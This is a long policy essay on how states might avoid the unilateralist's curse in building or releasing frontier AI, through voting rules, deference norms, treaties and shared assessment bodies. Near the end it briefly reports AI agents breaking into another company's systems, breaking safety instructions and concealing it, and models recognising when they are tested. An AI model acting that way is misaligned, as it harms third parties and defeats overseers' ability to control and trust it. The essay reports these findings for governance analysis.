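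*Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer model of the fifth experiment, describes one of the games, in which a prize was equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opened box A unless at least one member chose to impose box B. Each member received a private tip, between 51% and 100% reliable, about where the prize was, and decided in advance how reliable a tip had to be before acting on it.

The first three columns of figures below come from Baldava's model of the players' behavior, which was estimated from the experiment's data. The last column is a new calculation that assumes every player requires the average level of reliability and the prize is in box A.

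| Group size and prize | Reliability players required | Best level | Approximate chance of wrongly opening B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, 1 cent | 76% | 75% | 17% |
| 3 people, $1 | 80% | 75% | 11% |
| 40 people, 1 cent | 77% | 96% | 90% |
| 40 people, $1 | 81% | 96% | 77% |

The players apparently wanted to be about three-quarters sure before opening box B, however many others could act. That threshold was almost exactly right for a group of three but much too low for a group of forty, which would have wrongly opened B only about 6% of the time at the best threshold. Raising the prize made people more careful, although the best threshold depends only on the probabilities. Players in the small group became too careful. They made fewer harmful choices, but when the prize was in box B they would have missed it about a quarter of the time instead of a sixth.

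These findings are fairly encouraging about building frontier AI. Only two states can build it and both know the stakes are high, and Lewis and colleagues found less excess action under those conditions. Open-weight release is closer to the game with forty players, because many companies hold weights they could publish, and each may underestimate how much caution is needed when so many others could do the same.

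However, the players held back partly to avoid blame, which is different from concluding that the others might have better evidence. A leader who expected more blame for falling behind a rival than for causing a disaster would feel pressure to go ahead. The stakes were also far smaller than a state's, at one dollar in the high-stakes version of the game.

Other research is divided on whether responsibility makes people careful. *Higher-order risk preferences in social settings* reviews experiments in which people chose gambles for others as well as for themselves. Sutter found that people took more risk when others' money was at stake, while Füllbrunn and Luhan, using the same task in a different design, found that they took less. Several other teams found no significant effect. These experiments are a less direct test than those by Lewis and colleagues, because the gambles did not give one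 person the power to override others who might know more.

Governments also rarely leave such decisions to one person, and a group can share the blame. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of a doctor who records that colleagues confirmed a diagnosis, which helps her defend herself against both regret and a malpractice charge. Officials who approved a risky AI system together would have similar protection, so fear of sole responsibility might restrain them less than it restrained the players.

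Agreement within a government also doesn't show that the government has corrected its error. Intelligence analysts who believed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction still cite the consensus among agencies as their strongest excuse. But those agencies all served governments on one side of the dispute, so their agreement could not replace the judgment of states that had looked at the evidence and declined to act.

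## Whether states could agree to defer to one another

A government that doesn't correct for its own optimism can still agree in advance to let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor that wants the common good and is in a unilateralist situation should act alone less often. The reduction should be just large enough that, if everyone did the same, the group could expect to act neither too often nor too rarely.

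Actors can follow the principle by sharing evidence until they agree, or by discounting their own estimates as a rational bidder does. They can also keep their estimates but act as the group decides, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Governments may find this the easiest of the three, because they can comply without admitting they were wrong. Keeping their own estimates also helps the group, because if states changed their views to match the majority's, the next vote would reveal less about the evidence each had seen.

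### Four rules for a group of states

States could defer to an existing institution, even one without legal force. In the early 2000s, after two published studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that is easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on publishing it. But no international body has authority over frontier training runs or releases. Deferring to existing institutions would therefore mostly mean that each government follows its own laws, and the most permissive government would determine whether a risky AI is built or released.

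States could instead let one of them decide for all. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of a group's tallest member, because even an arbitrary choice of decider removes the curse. If a step's true value is −1, a single decider with typical errors would take it 16% of the time, and one with errors half as large would take it 2.3% of the time. But the decision would then depend on one government's judgment, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept the other's.

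Under a third rule, the states able to take the step hold a majority vote, follow the result and press the others to do the same. With five states, at least three governments, rather than one, must then be mistaken for a harmful step to go ahead, and its probability falls from 58% to about 3%.

| Rule for five states | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of missing a step worth +1 | Average gain over many steps |
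|---|---|---|---|
| Any state can act on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| One designated state decides | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Each state discounts its own estimate | 8% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |

The last column averages over good and harmful steps, as before. A group with perfect knowledge would earn 0.40, so a simple vote achieves most of the possible gain. Voting helps less when states make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two states' errors is 0.5, majority rule lowers the risk from 41% to about 11%.

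When states can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if it thinks a majority would approve. Bostrom and colleagues expect this fourth rule to help even when states predict one another's views badly, as long as the optimists realize that they are optimists. This condition is hard to meet because a state that knows only its own estimate, and has no reason to think steps of this kind are usually harmful, should expect the others to lean the same way as it does. Its imagined vote will then approve whatever it already favors. The rule restrains a state only if that state has some evidence of what the others think, such as their public refusals.

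Majority rule also doesn't help when only two states can act, as with building frontier AI at the end of 2026, because a majority of two is both of them. If either can go ahead alone, they take a step worth −1 in 29% of cases and miss a step worth +1 in 2.5%. If both must agree, they take the harmful step in 2.5% of cases and miss the beneficial one in 29%.

### States that stay outside

A deference norm is a rule under which a state lets a group, a vote or an institution decide, even if its own estimate differs. The figures for majority rule assume that all five states follow it. Suppose one state, chosen at random, is a hold-out that acts on its own estimate, while the other four act only if at least three of those four agree. The hold-out has a 16% chance of taking a step worth −1, and the other four add very little, so the chance that any state takes the step is about 17%. With two random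 hold-outs, that chance is 34%.

Hold-outs are unlikely to be random, though. If the most optimistic state always stays out, the risk goes back to 58%, because the highest of the five estimates still determines the outcome.

In the original example, five nations estimated the value of a step at −2.2, −1.7, −1.0, −0.4 and +0.3. The first four give up nothing by promising to follow a vote, since they weren't going to act anyway, and they gain protection from the fifth. Only the fifth gives up a step it wants to take. A norm that states can join after deciding whether they want to act will therefore attract the states that least need restraining.

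States do, however, have good reason to sign before they know which of them will be the optimist. A well-meaning state that hasn't yet formed an estimate should expect an average gain of 0.35 if all five follow majority rule, against 0.21 if none does. Being the only hold-out would also leave it worse off, with an average gain of 0.32. Many governments already have firm views on whether to build very capable AI, so it is late for an agreement about that one step. An agreement covering a long series of future decisions would restore some of the uncertainty, because nobody knows who will be most optimistic about each of them. The hold-outs would then be states that are generally optimistic, and the risk would lie somewhere between 17% and 58%.

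#### What would bring an optimist in

Other states could pay a potential hold-out to join, which suits a hold-out that acts out of self-interest. In the earlier example of a free driver, releasing a model's weights was worth +10 to one country and −3 to each of four others. The four could together offer the country anything between 10 and 12 not to release the weights, and all five could be at least as well off as if it had released them.

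A sincere optimist is harder to persuade with payments. If it counts everyone's gains equally, a payment from its neighbours gives it no reason to hold back, because its gain equals their loss. Such a state might still comply to preserve the norm. Suppose a single breach would end the norm and the state thinks the step is worth 0.6. That is about what the most optimistic of five states estimates, on average, when it wants to take a step that is really worth −1. Majority rule is worth 0.14 more per decision than letting each state decide for itself, so the state should hold back if it expects the norm to govern at least five later decisions of similar importance.

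Real governments have mixed motives, and proposals for AI agreements rely mainly on material inducements and pressure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions where that isn't enough. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country. That seems plausible for states that depend on imported chips. It is much less clear what inducement or threat could keep the United States or China from leaving.

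Members also need to know that the others are complying, and they need to detect a violation before it is complete. Inspectors who discover that a company has published a model's weights are too late to stop the release. Training is easier to catch in time, since a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one proposal in which auditors send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors don't learn what any chip is computing.

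Scher and colleagues would go further and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to complete the smallest training run that the proposal prohibits. A cheat would therefore need many more chips, which inspectors would have to find. Smugglers have already brought many chips into China, so the first inventory would have large gaps. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that independent auditors could verify limits on both development and deployment.

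### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting rule includes only actors able to take the step, partly because those actors are usually easy to identify. The researchers raise two objections to their own rule. First, if two of three capable actors approve of a step and nearly all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful, it seems morally wrong to count only the three. Second, the rule has the selection problem described earlier, because it leaves out actors that never developed the means because they judged the step to be a bad idea, and this tilts the vote towards going ahead.

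The tilt toward approval could be severe. In the earlier model, where states acquire the means only if an early estimate is favorable, a majority of five states with the means would approve a step worth −1 about 31% of the time, ten times as often as a majority of five states chosen at random.

Widening the vote would also solve the problem that, when only two states can build, a majority requires both of them to agree. Suppose three other governments join the vote, their errors are twice as large because they know less, and a step needs three of the five votes. The group would then take a step worth −1 about 10% of the time and miss a step worth +1 equally often, which is more balanced than either arrangement open to two states alone. The three extra voters improve the decision even though each is a worse judge than either builder. The difficulty is political, because the United States and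 China would hand the deciding votes to countries that give up nothing.

A broader objection to the principle of conformity is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. The strength of this objection also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and so revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most officials with access to those documents would presumably have voted against leaking them, but many people outside the government would have voted in favor. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that the curse may do some good where people are already too deferential, but the states now leading in AI are hardly too deferential.

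#### States that will not be bound

Suppose a fifth nation wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest excluding it. The other four give up some of their freedom to decide, so it seems unfair for the fifth to influence them without doing the same. Exclusion also gives the fifth a reason to commit to the result.

If the fifth nation votes honestly, its vote makes no difference to the risk. If it is in favor, it takes the step whatever the result, and if it is against, the step needs three of the other four votes, just as it would if they voted without it. The danger is that, in a race, a dishonest fifth nation could vote to stop the others and then go ahead alone, using the agreement to make sure it comes first.

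Full members could also misstate their estimates, and the voting method determines how much this can affect the result. If the five nations acted on the average of their stated estimates, the fifth could overturn the result by claiming that the step was worth +5.4 instead of +0.3. In a majority vote, an exaggerated estimate would still count as one vote.

States could still vote for their own advantage. A country some months behind has a motive to vote against any system that only its rival can build, however safe it thinks the system is, and the leader has a motive to declare it safe. The result would then reflect who stands to gain, and the calculations above would no longer apply, because they assume honest judgments about a common value.

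### How many votes a risky step should need

Requiring more votes makes harmful steps rarer and good ones easier to miss. With five states and independent errors of the usual size:

| Votes needed out of five | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of missing a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

If good and harmful steps are equally common, and missing a good step is as bad as taking a harmful one, it is best to require approval from three of the five states. But states can usually take a missed step later, so they lose only the value lost through delay. Requiring four votes is better than requiring three if the delay reduces the step's value by less than about a fifth. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only if the delay reduces it by less than about 0.7%, so the case for giving every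 state a veto is far weaker than the case for a supermajority.

These figures also assume that each state votes according to its own estimate. Under simple majority rule, a state has no reason to do otherwise, because its vote matters only when the other four are split two against two, and their opinions then roughly cancel out. If the step needs four votes, a state's vote matters only when three of the others are in favor and one is against. Like the jurors described earlier, a government with mild doubts might then vote yes, which would make a supermajority less protective than the table suggests.

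#### Letting the hardest-to-convince member decide

All of this takes the evidence as given, but the company that wants to release a system produces much of the evidence about it, and how much it produces depends on whom it has to persuade. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, studies a committee that must decide on a policy that may be good or bad. The members all want good policies to pass and bad ones to fail, but some want to be surer than others before they approve. A lobbyist wants approval either way and can run a public test of any design at no cost. Members can then pay for their own private research before they vote.

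Akkar proves that the best voting rule is to let the most demanding member decide alone. No other rule makes a bad policy less likely to pass, makes a good policy more likely to pass, or reduces the burden of research on any member.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the company can choose how strict a test to run. If the decider will approve the system when it is 80% confident that the system is safe, the company's best choice is a test that every safe system and 25% of unsafe ones pass. A pass then makes the system 80% likely to be safe, so the company has no reason to offer a stricter test. If the decider requires 95% confidence, the company has to offer a test that only about 5% of unsafe systems pass. Safe systems pass both tests, so the higher threshold gives the decider better evidence without blocking any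 safe systems.

Akkar's result differs from the table, in which the strictest rule misses most good steps, because the states in the table are limited to the evidence they have, while Akkar's lobbyist can always produce more. Earlier work on committees shows a similar split. Akkar cites Persico's finding that rules requiring large majorities are often a mistake when members have to do their own research, because such rules discourage that research. Akkar also cites Alonso and Câmara's finding that unanimity works best when an outside politician supplies all the information and voters' preferences are close enough.

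For frontier AI, then, the choice depends on whether a developer could prove its system safe if required to. Tests can give fairly direct evidence about some dangers, such as whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. But nobody has a test that every controllable superintelligence would pass and nearly every uncontrollable one would fail, and without one the most demanding state would keep saying no.

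In Akkar's model, the lobbyist also can't hide a bad result, whereas companies choose much of what they disclose. The model assumes that every committee member is willing to approve a policy it knows to be good. A state that would lose from a rival's success even if the system were perfectly safe doesn't meet this assumption. It isn't demanding in Akkar's sense, because no evidence could persuade it. The theorem supports giving the decision to the most cautious government only if that government is cautious about the risk rather than hostile to the builder.

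### The recombinant DNA moratorium

American biologists once roughly followed the principle of conformity. By the early 1970s they had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. Many laboratories could do the experiments, and an accident at one might have been enough to spread disease. In mid-1974 a large group of microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on this recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines for resuming the work.

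The scientists reached both decisions by consensus, without a formal vote. For about eight months, laboratories were not supposed to go ahead based on their own judgment of the risk, and afterwards the conference's judgment replaced theirs. The moratorium, which came before any known accident, shows that people can agree to wait for a joint decision even when each could take a risky step alone and has professional reasons to take it first.

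The biologists' moratorium was much easier to keep than an agreement between rival states would be. The people it restricted had proposed it themselves, so those most likely to refuse had agreed from the start. The delay was also short and had a natural end. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have struggled to benefit, because the reward for an experiment comes from publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach to the colleagues, journals and funders the biologist's career depended on. A state that secretly trains a powerful AI system, however, can use it without telling anyone and has no funder to answer to.

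The biologists also had little reason to fear that they would lose more than credit for a discovery if someone else got there first. The precedent gives some reason to hope that states could defer to one another when they honestly disagree about the risks of frontier AI, but it provides almost no evidence about how to restrain an actor determined to go ahead.

### Proposals for binding limits

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would settle most decisions in advance. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The 10²⁴ limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation. Because better methods keep increasing what the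 same computation can achieve, the agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

A government could not carry out a prohibited run even if it thought the run was perfectly safe. It would have to defer to the judgment of both the signatories, which accept the limits at the start, and an Executive Council, which could adjust the limits later. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could add others with significant power or influence over AI development. Scher and colleagues want it small so that it can respond quickly. If both members had to agree before the limits could rise, the council would work like the two-state vote described earlier, which allows few harmful steps but misses many beneficial ones. Countries outside the council would be subject to rules they had no vote on.

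Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. To deal with hold-outs, they propose measures ranging from export controls and visa bans to disrupting a hold-out's project if necessary. They list substantial drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspections leak secrets, and they concede that the political will does not yet exist.

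*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Like the draft agreement, a ban requires the signatories to make one collective judgment at the start. This avoids repeated votes, each of which would be another chance to approve a harmful step by mistake. It also means the most optimistic governments must be persuaded at signing, when they know exactly what they are giving up.

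Belfield proposes a looser system modelled on the regulation of nuclear power. Each country would regulate its own developers, at first by requiring them to notify the government of large training runs and perhaps later by requiring approval for those runs. An International AI Agency, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common safeguards and check that national regulators met them. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries with certified regulators to import the most advanced chips.

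This gives potential hold-outs a concrete reason to join, and the supply of chips is concentrated enough to make the threat credible. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has six to 59 manufacturers. But the inducement is weakest for the two states whose participation matters most, because the United States already controls much of the supply and China is building its own. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend on very large amounts of computing power, and accepts that the scheme would be much less compelling if better algorithms made that unnecessary.

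Under Belfield's system, the agency certifies national regulators, which still decide whether to approve each training run. Certification should exclude the most careless governments, which earlier calculations suggest would help considerably. But if five certified regulators each make independent errors of ordinary size, any one of them can still approve a step that the other four would refuse. Replacing the single state's judgment would require the agency, or its members by vote, to decide whether to approve each system above some level of danger.

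### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have started talking, but neither has offered to defer to anyone. After their September 2026 summit at the White House, President Trump and Xi Jinping announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained what kind of incident would qualify. By mid-November the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

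Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Better tests could make both governments' estimates more accurate, but each would still act on its own. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The incident channel is also limited because a warning that something has gone wrong comes after the state has taken the risky step.

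When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Xi's position is weak evidence that China would accept a binding vote, because a country that is behind has more to gain from coordination than the country that is ahead, whatever it believes about the danger.

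The meeting did produce one substantive limit. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This rules out a use of AI in advance, however highly a government might rate it, so it works a little like a deference norm. But neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and each country would apparently judge its own compliance. The agreement also doesn't limit what AI either country can build or release.

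Distrust continued during the talks. The US government tightened its chip restrictions in the same week, and Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.

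## What a shared assessment body could and could not correct

Governments that won't let others decide for them might still accept a common account of the facts. A shared assessment body is an international body that assesses the risk for all states. It could pool evidence so that every government sees what the others have seen, turn that evidence into a single estimate, advisory or binding, or decide whether a risky step goes ahead. These functions protect against the curse to very different degrees.

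### Pooling evidence, issuing one estimate and deciding

If the same five states, with independent errors of the usual size, each act on their own estimate of a step worth −1, at least one takes it 58% of the time. If all five act on the average of their estimates, they take it only about 1.3% of the time, and they miss a step worth +1 just as rarely. Over many steps, using the average gains them a mean of 0.36, slightly more than the 0.35 from a majority vote, because a vote ignores how strong each state's evidence is.

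An advisory report that halved each state's error, but left the errors independent and the decisions national, would lower the risk only to about 11%. That is more than eight times the risk when all five states act on the average of their estimates.

Governments that read the same report would share some of its errors, so the result depends on how much weight they give it. Suppose the error in the report's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each state also has its own independent estimate, whose error has the usual standard deviation of 1.

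| How the five governments use the report | Chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 |
|---|---|
| They ignore it | 58% |
| They give it the same weight as their own estimate | 16% |
| They give it four times the weight of their own estimate | 3.5% |
| They act on the report alone | 2.3% |

A single government judges most accurately when it gives the report four times the weight of its own evidence. A lone state that did this would take the harmful step 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% if it followed the report alone. But when all five states use their own evidence, the one with the most favorable evidence may go ahead, and the group does worse than if they had all followed the report alone. An advisory report therefore leaves some of the curse in place even if each government gives it the best weight for its own accuracy.

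Sharing evidence without agreeing on an estimate has a similar weakness. Bostrom and colleagues call it a first line of defence, but they warn that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and a joint discussion. If five governments share everything they know, but each then interprets it with an independent error of 0.5, the risk is about 22%, compared with 1.3% if they all interpret it the same way. Sharing evidence can also be the risky act that governments disagree about. A body that collected detailed evidence of how a model helps people design a pathogen would hold dangerous information, and each member government it informed could leak it.

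A body with the power to decide does no better than an advisory one if every state follows the advice. But if one of the five states trusts its own experts instead, while the other four act on the average of their own estimates, the risk is about 18%. A binding decision would remove most of that risk only if the dissenting state accepted it, so the problem of hold-outs remains.

The two states that can build frontier AI would make fewer mistakes by pooling their estimates than by voting. Voting leaves a 29% chance of taking a step worth −1 if one yes vote is enough, or of missing a step worth +1 if both must agree. Acting on the average of their two estimates reduces both errors to 8%. If they also had an independent outside estimate with an error of 0.5, and weighted all three by accuracy, both errors would fall to 0.7%. A good outside panel could help even governments that know more about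 AI than most of the world does.

### How a shared estimate can fail

If every state relies on the same estimate, one mistake can mislead them all. Adding experts helps only if they make different mistakes. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, the average of five experts wrongly favors a step worth −1 in 9.8% of cases, and the average of forty does so in 8.1%. No number of experts could bring the figure below 7.9%. But if five states with equally correlated errors each decided alone, the chance that at least one would wrongly favor the step would be much higher, at 41%.

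Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the states that can build know the most. Suppose two builders have errors of the usual size and three other states have errors twice as large. A body that combined all five estimates, giving more weight to the better-informed states, would wrongly favor the step 5% of the time. Without the builders' evidence, it would be wrong 19% of the time, more often than either builder judging alone (16%), so the builders would have good reason to ignore it.

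Chatham House doubts that either China or the United States will share enough information. China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through international agreements. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose the systems' weaknesses. If a developer shares only its favorable results, the shared estimate could be less accurate than if it had shared nothing.

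A body that needs consensus may also publish few useful warnings. Suppose five experts hold the same estimates as their five governments and publish a verdict only if they all agree on whether a step is good or harmful. If the step is worth −1, they all judge it harmful 42% of the time, but in those cases no government would have wanted to take it anyway. In nearly all other cases the experts disagree and publish nothing, and a government whose expert favors the step goes ahead.

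Experts can avoid this by publishing a range of estimates, or a majority view with the dissents attached. Governments negotiating a text find that harder. Chatham House notes that critics criticized two recent UN agreements, including the Global Digital Compact that led to the UN's AI panel, as reflecting the lowest common denominator.

Governments can also agree on the facts and still choose opposite policies. Suppose they all accept that a system has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe. A government that considers catastrophe twenty times as bad as success is good should stop, since the highest risk it should accept is about 5%. One that considers catastrophe five times as bad should go ahead, since its limit is about 17%. The shared estimate also would not restrain a government that expects to keep most of the gains, or one that is certain a rival will deploy first.

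### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 Bletchley summit. Belfield describes it as a series of reports on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and meant to inform the international AI summits. Around a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers. The writers review existing research and don't recommend policies. Their role gives them no right to examine a company's unreleased models.

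The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that turn out to be unnecessary, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The second, from February 2026, warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested. This matters for any shared assessment because, if a model behaves better in tests than in use, every government that relies on those tests will underestimate its risks.

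The report is closer to pooling evidence than to issuing one estimate. It gives governments a common account of what researchers know and where they disagree, but it doesn't assess whether a particular system is worth building or releasing, so two governments can accept every finding and still reach opposite decisions.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and allows shorter briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The panel synthesises existing research and does not cover military uses of AI. The resolution gives it no power to test models or to demand evidence from companies or governments.

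The panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. Those limits should make the members' errors less alike, but all the members draw on the same published research, much of it from the companies that build the systems. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that four members work mainly for large American technology companies. These members may understand frontier systems better than their colleagues, but their employers have a stake in the panel's conclusions.

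The United States, one of the two states able to build frontier AI, has rejected the panel. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer quotes an American official as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies", although the panel has no such authority. China's delegate asked the panel to concentrate on helping countries develop their own AI capacity.

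The founding resolution had left open how members would handle differences of opinion, and Britain's delegate urged them to agree on a procedure and publish it. A clear rule for recording dissent would help the panel avoid staying silent when its members disagree, as can happen under a consensus requirement.

#### What the panel has found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a version of the evidence dilemma, in which proof of a danger may arrive only after the chance to prevent it has passed. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, says in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

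The pace of AI progress limits the usefulness of an annual report. The panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, it grows roughly three- to eightfold between annual reports. The thematic briefs can appear sooner, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny.

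The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), examines an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It identifies three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It also warned that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents.

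Evidence of this kind should make an overoptimistic government more cautious. But the panel did not predict a severe loss of control or put a probability on one. A government that thinks the chance of catastrophe is 4% and one that thinks it is 8% could both accept the whole brief. They would still make opposite decisions in the earlier example, where building was worthwhile only if that chance was below about 5%.

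The second brief concerned the benefits of AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's advice that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build narrower ones. If governments believe this, fewer will see a reason to build frontier AI, which would help keep the number of builders low. But the advice also gives governments a reason to want companies to keep publishing model weights, so it might encourage the step that best fits the unilateralist's curse.

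In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's attempt at neutrality distorted its first report. The report's definition of AI, a consensus of forty experts, avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the models. Salvaggio expects governments to carry that omission into their policies. If so, a shared source could spread the same error among governments that might otherwise have made different errors.

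The panel's findings have prompted calls for something stronger. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. So far he has only asked governments to begin talks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), and he leaves office at the end of December. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms in the session that opens in September 2027.

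### Joint tests by national institutes

The government institutes that test AI systems can produce new evidence, unlike a panel that reviews published research. In September 2024, Belfield listed the members of their international network as ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, together with the EU's AI Office. China was not a member, though it had committed to setting up its own institute.

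In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined a Meta model whose weights were already public. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Two institutes testing the same model may therefore give their governments different estimates only because their methods differ. This suggests that joint testing can also help by getting institutes to agree on a method, which would remove that source of disagreement. But if the method is poor, it will mislead all the institutes that use it.

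In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies had agreed to this, and the institutes could not block either model. Belfield proposes adding independent tests throughout training and, eventually, national regulators that could stop a company from deploying a model.

In 2026, a joint American and British test found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind American models at cyberattacks. The result entered the American debate over regulation, and President Trump's adviser David Sacks defended a light approach after the test. The administration already favored that approach, so it may have used the test more to defend its policy than to shape it. Beijing, the other government whose judgment matters most, took no part in the test.

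### Comparisons with climate science and chemical weapons

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known model for an advisory body. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Each assessment cycle takes six to seven years. The founders of the UN's AI panel gave governments no such role. Developing countries had wanted some link to governments, but richer ones strongly opposed any channel for political influence.

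A government that has approved a summary will find it harder to dispute the findings later, but it can use the approval process to weaken or delay them. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that approving IPCC texts has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI panel can publish findings within months of an event, even if governments dislike them, but no government has committed to accepting them. Speed probably matters more than government approval for an irreversible step, such as releasing a model's weights, because a warning that arrives afterwards is useless.

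The IPCC has given governments a common scientific basis for climate negotiations, but it only advises them, and each country still sets its own emissions. Climate policy is mostly a conflict of interests, since every country gains from its own emissions and shares the damage with the rest of the world. A shared estimate of the danger from AI could achieve more if governments disagreed mainly about how large that danger is, but if they disagreed mainly about who should win, it could achieve about as little as the IPCC's has on climate.

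The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has powers that these advisory bodies lack. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons and requires members to declare and destroy any they hold. The organisation's inspectors can enter declared sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request an inspection anywhere on the suspected state's territory, and that state has no right to refuse. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years.

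| Body | Evidence it can use | Who settles the findings | Power over a national decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Existing research | Independent experts | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Existing research | Its forty members | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Tests of public models, and of unreleased ones when developers agree | The institutes taking part | None |
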